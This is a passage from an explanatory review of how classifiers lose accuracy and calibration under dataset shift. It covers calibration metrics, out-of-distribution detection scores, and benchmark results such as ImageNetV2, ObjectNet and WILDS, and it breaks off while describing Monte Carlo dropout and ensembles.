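# Accuracy, confidence and out-of-distribution detection when data shift

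## What is dataset shift, and how are accuracy and confidence measured under it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers train it on a collection of labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same collection. The test result is a good guide to later performance only if later inputs resemble that collection, and often they do not. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the distribution the classifier encounters in use. Under shift, the classifier tends to give more wrong answers, and the probabilities it attaches to its answers tend to stop matching how often those answers are right.

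In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on chest X-rays from hospitals other than the ones where they were trained. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each neural network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. A network trained at NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did detectably worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so a loss of this size was unlikely to be detected.

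Later work has found similar results. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, used images from two outside sources to test networks trained at Duke University. The AUC for malignancy fell by 0.12 on average, but the test sets were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The decline was much clearer for classifying the margin of a mass, where one network's AUC fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory University. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites a finding that 81% of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data.

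### The kinds of shift

Let $p(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in training, and $q(x,y)$ the joint distribution in use. The kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution changes from $p$ to $q$.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but not the rule linking input to label, $q(y|x) = p(y|x)$. The standard example is a new scanner, which produces a slightly different image of the same lungs without changing the correct diagnosis. The X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH differed enough that when Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone, it was right on more than 99.9% of images from each.

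Label shift, which medical authors call prevalence shift, changes the class frequencies, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, while the inputs within each class look as they did before, $q(x|y) = p(x|y)$. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a pandemic, which makes a lung infection more common without altering what it looks like on an X-ray. The right probability for a given X-ray nevertheless changes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the new background odds to the old. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 90% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this is correct at Mount Sinai. If prevalence were the only difference between the hospitals, the correct odds at NIH would be

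$$9 \times \frac{0.012/0.988}{0.342/0.658} \approx 0.21,$$

which is a probability of about 17%.

Under concept shift, the same input has a different correct label than before, $q(y|x) \neq p(y|x)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates it with classes whose meaning depends on a frame of reference. For example, if radiologists agree to follow up smaller lung nodules than before, an image that was correctly labelled "no action" should now be labelled "follow-up". Differences in labelling practice can have the same effect. NIH's labels came from software that applied handwritten rules to radiologists' reports, whereas Mount Sinai's came from a statistical model fitted to 405 reports, and the two methods may well label some X-rays differently.

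Semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that was absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane, so any class it predicts is wrong. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). For a network that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, oedema and healthy, an X-ray of a knee is far OOD because it looks clearly different from the training images. A chest X-ray showing tuberculosis is near OOD and much easier to mistake for one of the known classes.

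Papers use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) merges concept shift and semantic shift into one category, and many authors use "OOD" for both new scanners and new diseases. Real data can also shift in several ways at once. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the training images showed mostly moles, while the outside images included smartphone photographs and showed mostly basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, fell by 14.6 percentage points. Because the cameras and the mix of diagnoses changed together, their effects on accuracy can't be separated.

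Different kinds of shift need different corrections. For label shift, adjusting the output probabilities can be enough, as in the calculation above. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes an adjustment that needs only an estimate of the new class frequencies and no labelled images from the new site. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the same adjustment can badly damage calibration when the true cause is covariate shift. Their own formula for label shift mistakenly holds $P(Y|X)$ fixed, although the calculation above shows that this quantity changes with prevalence.

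### Logits, softmax and confidence

Most neural classifiers end with the same two steps. The last layer outputs one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $\pi_k$ that sum to one:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the logits for pneumonia, oedema and healthy are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 23.8 gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts pneumonia, the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.84. A pneumonia logit of 4 would have raised the confidence to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many confident mistakes to this rapid growth of the exponential, since small additions to the logits change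 the probabilities a great deal. The formula also has no "none of these" option, so the three probabilities sum to one even when the image is of a knee.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat y$ the predicted class and $c$ its confidence, calibration requires

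$$\Pr(\hat y = y \mid c) = c \quad \text{for every value of } c.$$

The probability on the left is defined for a particular population of inputs, so the same network may satisfy the condition at one hospital and violate it at another.

### Expected calibration error, Brier score and log-likelihood

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to the confidence of the predicted class, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

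$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The other two measures use the probability vector of each prediction directly. The Brier score is the squared distance between that vector and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of input $i$ and 0 for all others. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability that the network gave to the true class, $\pi_{i,y_i}$. For both, lower is better:

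$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\pi_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \pi_{i,y_i}.$$

Some authors also divide the Brier score by the number of classes $K$, which makes their values $K$ times smaller. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses this form.

For example, a model might make 1,000 predictions in a two-class problem, all with 90% confidence. Before a shift, 900 of them are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. After the shift, only 600 are correct but the confidence is still 90%, so the gap is 0.30. A correct prediction has a Brier score of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and a wrong one has a score of $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. The NLL is about 0.11 for a correct prediction and 2.30 for a wrong one. The last column of the table shows the case where the confidence is lowered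 to 60%.

| | Before the shift | After the shift | After, at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| NLL | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Lowering the confidence brings the ECE back to zero, but the Brier score and the NLL only partly recover, because the network is still wrong four times in ten. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all logits by one fitted number, which can correct the confidence but leaves every predicted class unchanged. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, can change the predictions as well.

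Each measure has weaknesses. In the ECE, overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Suppose a network outputs 90% for every image and is right on all images from one scanner and 80% of those from another. With equal numbers of each, the ECE is zero, though the confidence is off by 0.10 on both scanners. The NLL has no upper limit, so a few extreme mistakes can dominate it. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001, for example, produces a loss of 6.9. The Brier score for one prediction cannot exceed 2, but it barely changes whether a rare event was given a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

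### Calibrated and useless

A more basic problem with relying on calibration alone is that a program can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one patient from another. A program that ignored the X-ray and output a 34.2% chance of pneumonia for every patient at Mount Sinai would always predict "no pneumonia" with 65.8% confidence, and it would be right 65.8% of the time. Its ECE would be exactly zero, but a doctor would learn nothing from it beyond the hospital's average rate of pneumonia.

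The Brier score and the NLL expose this because both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For the Brier score with two classes the proof takes a line. If a patient's true chance of pneumonia is $t$ and the stated chance is $r$, the expected score is

$$2t(1-r)^2 + 2(1-t)r^2 = 2t(1-t) + 2(r-t)^2.$$

The term $2t(1-t)$ comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term $2(r-t)^2$ is a penalty that is zero only when $r = t$. Suppose the X-rays divide the Mount Sinai patients into some with a 90% chance of pneumonia and others with a 10% chance. A program that outputs these probabilities scores 0.18. The constant program incurs the penalty on every patient and scores 0.45, although both programs have an ECE of zero. If the constant program were used at NIH, where 98.8% of X-rays show no pneumonia, it would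 no longer be calibrated, because its confidence would still be 65.8%, which is 0.33 below its accuracy there.

Conversely, a network sometimes ranks patients fairly well but gives probabilities that are far off. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* gives this as a reason not to judge clinical systems by their ranking alone. In an extreme example from Zech and colleagues, the slope of the calibration plot, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

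### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy and ECE need true labels from among the known classes, so neither applies to a picture of a knee, but we can measure whether the system flags it. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest such score, the negative of the confidence in the predicted class, $-\max_k \pi_k(x)$. It is usually called maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is still the baseline for the more elaborate scores that followed.

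Researchers generally report the AUROC, which is the AUC above applied to OOD and ID inputs. It is the chance that a random OOD input is scored as more anomalous than a random ID input, with ties counting half (*In or Out?*, 2023). Guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, yet the AUROC was 90% because the network was usually more confident on real digits. Confidence can therefore separate the two groups well even when it is badly wrong as a probability of being correct. In other cases it separates them poorly. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting words from blogs was only 61%.

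The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Two error rates at a 95% threshold are commonly used and easy to confuse.

FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested how well a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, could detect images cropped from another collection. With MSP as the score, the AUROC was high, at 95.3%, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that about a third of the OOD images passed.

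FAR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports this rate for text classifiers.

FPR95 and FAR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose there are 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and 90 of the OOD images have lower confidence than every ID image while the other 10 have higher confidence than every ID image. The AUROC is 90%. A threshold that accepts 95 ID images accepts only those 10 OOD images, so the FPR95 is 10%. But to flag 95 OOD images, the detector must flag five of the 10 with high confidence, and therefore every ID image as well, so the FAR95 is 100%.

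Metrics with similar names can differ in which class they treat as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the usual convention of treating ID inputs as the positive class, so its "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, uses practically the same phrase but treats anomalies as the positive class, so its metric is FAR95.

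None of these figures reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 images are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 34.7% catches six or seven of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990.

### Three separate aims

A hospital that wants a robust classifier may want it to stay accurate on shifted data, to signal when its answer is probably wrong, or to recognise data unlike its training data. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. If the network correctly reads an image from a new scanner, flagging the image as unfamiliar would only waste a radiologist's time. A faint shadow on an X-ray from the home hospital may closely resemble the training data and still deserve low confidence. The network in the earlier example cannot classify a tuberculosis X-ray correctly, so the best it can do is abstain.

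The research literature makes the same distinctions. Hendrycks and colleagues divide robustness into generalising to OOD inputs and detecting them, and observe that in computer vision higher accuracy does not reliably bring better detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two problems, though they apply the same score to both. Li and colleagues object to using one score, arguing that softmax confidence reflects uncertainty about which known class is right, not uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of them. The faint shadow will often receive lower confidence than a tuberculosis X-ray whose features happen to match those of pneumonia.

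## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when the data shift?

Most measurements of lost accuracy are based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. Around 2019 to 2021, several groups tested networks trained on these collections on images that differed from the training images in a known way. The classes stayed the same, so every image had a correct answer among the classes the networks had learned. Most of the networks date from 2012 to 2020, so their accuracy losses are not estimates for current systems.

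### Artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the ImageNet-C test set by using software to damage ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They also made a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, which Ovadia and colleagues later used to study confidence. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test networks on damage that is new to them.

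The scores are relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on undamaged images. Then

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

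The mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE are averages over the 15 corruptions. The mCE compares total errors, and the relative mCE compares how much the error rate rises when the images are corrupted.

The two scores give a rough estimate of accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had a clean error of 23.9%, an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%. AlexNet's clean error was 43.5%. If $a$ is AlexNet's average error on corrupted images, in percent, then $0.767a - 23.9 \approx 1.05(a - 43.5)$, so $a$ is about 77%. The scores of several other networks give nearly the same value.

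| Network | Accuracy, clean images | mCE | Relative mCE | Estimated accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 41% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 52% |

ResNet-50 was far more accurate than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption lowered its accuracy by about 35 points, slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two. The larger ResNeXt-101 lost about 27 points. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by type of corruption. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, but 89% as many when the images looked as if seen through frosted glass.

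### Newly collected photographs

A much milder shift arises when researchers repeat the procedure that produced the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They gathered photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had done, and paid workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to select those that showed each class. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10.

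All the networks did worse on the new images. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ImageNet to 67.0% on ImageNetV2, and the best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the networks lost about 3 to 15 percentage points.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be the errors on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ the errors on the distributions behind them:

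$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The drop in accuracy could come from reuse of the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, or chance. With 10,000 images, chance amounts to about one point either way. Reuse can inflate scores on the old test set because, over the years, developers keep whatever happens to score well on it. If this were the main cause, later networks should gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each additional point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. This comparison would not detect a penalty that was the same for every network, but a difference between the distributions is the more likely explanation.

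### When the new test set is harder

That difference could simply mean that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then chose three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images and checked the labels by hand. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, which is the set used for the results above. It fell by only 3.2 points on a set of images with frequencies of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points on a set of the most frequently selected images. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs were chosen.

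Even the matched set was probably harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in the selection frequencies had biased the matching. If half of all workers would select a certain photograph, at least seven in a group of ten will select it about 17% of the time, making it look like a clearer example than it is. If the new pool has more such photographs than ImageNet, matching the recorded frequencies will let too many of them in. Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained, with a margin of 1.5.

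*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* had five trained people classify images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Their accuracy was the same on both test sets, while every network's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2. On the 590 classes of objects, people beat the best network by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and 10 on ImageNetV2.

These findings are compatible. The new images may be less typical without being ambiguous, so a crowd worker skimming a grid would pass over more of them, but a trained person would still name them correctly. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the test is harder or the network has a weakness. If people's accuracy holds steady on the same images, as it did here, at least part of the drop is due to a weakness in the network.

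Wrong or incomplete labels can also distort the comparison. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining mistakes of leading networks on ImageNet and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. A network will score differently on two test sets with different rates of labelling error, even if it recognises the objects in both equally well.

### Unusual viewpoints and shortcut features

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) varied the photographs more deliberately. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, and an app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on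 both test sets, but the gap remained large.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the loss to shortcut features, which help predict the label in the training data but have no stable connection with the object. For instance, if most photographs of teapots show a kitchen, a network can use the kitchen to recognise teapots. ObjectNet's photographs were taken in randomly chosen rooms, so the room no longer helps.

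In the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, a network could score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, because the hospital was easy to identify and pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%). If we pool equal numbers of X-rays from each hospital, about 97% of those with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, compared with 40% of those without it. A program that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.50, the same as guessing, within either hospital. A high AUC on pooled data is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the disease, although this calculation doesn't show how much any particular network relied on the hospital.

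Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss on ObjectNet comes from shortcuts. Barbu and colleagues found that further training on ObjectNet images brought only small improvements, and took this as evidence that the random rooms, rotations and viewpoints cause the difficulty. *ObjectNet Dataset*, a reanalysis from 2020, argues that they should have cropped out the target object instead of giving the networks whole scenes containing several objects. A network shown a whole scene may label the table under a teapot, which is a different mistake from failing to recognise the teapot. Barbu and colleagues said that the objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden, but some of the loss of 40 to 45 points may still come from clutter.

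### Hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. Three of its image datasets separate training from testing by hospital, camera or time and region:

- Camelyon17 contains patches of breast cancer tissue, and the task is to detect tumour. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, where the staining and imaging differ.
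- iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The test cameras are new, so the angles, lighting and backgrounds differ.
- FMoW contains satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region.

The loss on Camelyon17 varies so much between networks that a single average would be misleading. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on it. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Large differences remained even after they averaged ten training runs for each type of network. A hospital that chose between these networks by their accuracy on familiar data could end up with a good one or a useless one.

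### Accuracy on the line

On most of the other datasets, ID accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. Miller and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ID accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, with one point per model. The points for a given shift usually lay close to a straight line.

The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy by $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale is needed because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Recht and colleagues' line for raw CIFAR-10 accuracies, for example, reaches zero at an original accuracy of 43%, which makes no sense for a classifier still far better than chance. On the probit scale the relationship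 is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + v.$$

AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on ImageNet to 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-152's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. A rough line through these two points has a slope of about 0.96 when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function). For a network with 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts 72.6% on ImageNetV2. The best ImageNet network, which had that accuracy, scored 72.2%.

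Miller and colleagues found that a larger network, longer training or more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line but not off it. Such changes raise shifted accuracy, but only as much as the higher ID accuracy predicts. A model on the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, would lose no accuracy under the shift.

A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how a line could arise. Suppose image difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a network of skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

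$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

Since $s$ enters linearly, plotting the accuracies on any two test sets against each other gives a straight line. In this model, the new test set differs only in how hard its images are. A harder test alone can therefore produce a straight line, so we can learn little from it about why accuracy fell.

### What counts as robustness above the line

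A model above the line does better on shifted data than its ID accuracy predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measures effective robustness as the model's vertical distance from the line. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, fitted to raw accuracies, predicts 63% for a network with 75% on ImageNet. If the network scores 66% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 3 points.

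A network can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted images. Suppose the same network had 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, exactly on the line, before its developers modified it to be more robust. The modification lifted it 3 points above the line but lowered its accuracy on the shifted images by 2.6 points, so a user who cares about those images should prefer the original.

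Training on different data can move a model above the line that relates accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, has high effective robustness on several natural shifts from ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that adding more data from the same distribution does not have this effect. Pretraining on other data does not always increase effective robustness either. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or FMoW, the networks became more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line.

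In the same study, Miller and colleagues tested for bias towards the training set by applying ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in ImageNet, without further training. Nothing in these networks' training favoured CIFAR-10's original test images over the newer ones in CIFAR-10.2. They lost less accuracy on the newer images than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Bias from training therefore seems to explain part of the loss, and another part seems to arise because the newer images are harder for current methods.

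### Where the relationship weakens or reverses

The fit varies greatly between shifts. The table gives $R^2$ values from Miller and colleagues, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 |
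| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness change | 0.940 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Equal Gaussian noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

Gaussian noise has one of the weakest fits between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues suggest that the pattern of the noise matters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, which damages fine detail especially badly. Two networks with equal ID accuracy may rely on fine detail to different degrees and so lose very different amounts of accuracy. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

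Higher ID accuracy can also come with lower OOD accuracy. Suppose one network relies only on a mark on the X-ray that matches the diagnosis 95% of the time at the home hospital and 50% of the time elsewhere, while another relies on visible signs of disease and is right 85% of the time at both. The first network is more accurate at the home hospital but much less accurate elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative, and that shortcut features can contribute. Improving ID accuracy is still a sensible default, but it can reduce OOD accuracy when a strong shortcut is available.

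### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions are easy to make and control, but results on them may not apply to real changes in the data. The result that applies most reliably is that networks that are more accurate before a shift usually remain more accurate after it. This holds for fog, brightness changes, new photographs and satellite images, but not for Camelyon17.

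Gains from particular robustness methods transfer less well. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding images repainted in other styles to ResNet-50's training data lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that most robustness methods of its time gave no robustness to the small changes between neighbouring video frames. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand adversarial changes (tiny alterations chosen to cause errors). Its accuracy on their new photographs lay almost exactly on the same line as that of ordinary networks.

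Recent work has found the same problem with other methods. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, some based on agreement between models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution that most studies of calibration under shift use only corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet. Their own study uses realistic shifts, including new scanners, staining methods and locations.

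### Current models

Neither special training methods nor larger models have removed the problem. Yu and colleagues write that no existing algorithm for generalising to shifted data has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples. For newer models that accept both images and text, *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a notable fall in performance across ten leading systems, even on common types of object. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an image contains a certain object. Its OOD cases include objects that are peripheral to the scene and objects that look unusual.

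These results are hard to compare with the older ones. The developers of many current models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot verify that a test image is new to the model. Lin and colleagues instead selected their OOD cases using models that score how well an image matches a description, and people then checked the cases. Those models already performed poorly on the selected cases, so the selection partly explains a lower score on them. As with ImageNetV2, human accuracy on the same questions would help separate the test's difficulty from the models' weakness.

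## What did the 2019 evaluation of uncertainty under shift find?

A loss of accuracy does less harm if confidence falls with it, because users can still tell roughly how much to rely on the classifier and can pass doubtful cases to a person. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidence does fall with accuracy by comparing seven ways of producing probabilities on images, text, advertising data and DNA sequences. In several cases they increased the shift step by step. They knew of no earlier comparison on this scale.

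All seven methods output only probabilities for the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues left out detectors that need examples of OOD data or have an extra "none of the above" class, because their different assumptions would make a fair comparison difficult.

### Plain softmax and temperature scaling

The baseline is an ordinary network that processes each input once and takes its confidence directly from the softmax function.

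Temperature scaling keeps this network and corrects its confidence after training. Guo and colleagues derived it from Platt scaling, an older method that fits a multiplier and an offset to a classifier's raw score. Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature $T$, and divides every logit by it:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer trains the network and freezes its weights, then runs it on labelled examples held out from training. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on those examples and uses it for every later input. With logits of 3, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, oedema and healthy, the plain network's confidence in pneumonia is 0.84. At $T = 2$, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises confidence.

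Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the later inputs. To see what can happen when they don't, suppose a two-class network makes every prediction with 90% confidence but is right on only 80% of the held-out examples. Its two logits differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and 80% confidence needs a difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the temperature $T$ is about 1.6. If a shift then lowers accuracy to 60% without changing the logits, the corrected network's confidence is still 80%, which is 20 points too high, compared with 30 points for the uncorrected network. Closing the gap would take a temperature of about 5.4, and fitting that value would normally require labelled examples of the shifted data.

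### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

The other methods make several predictions for the same input and average the probabilities:

$$\bar\pi_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_k^{(m)}(x).$$

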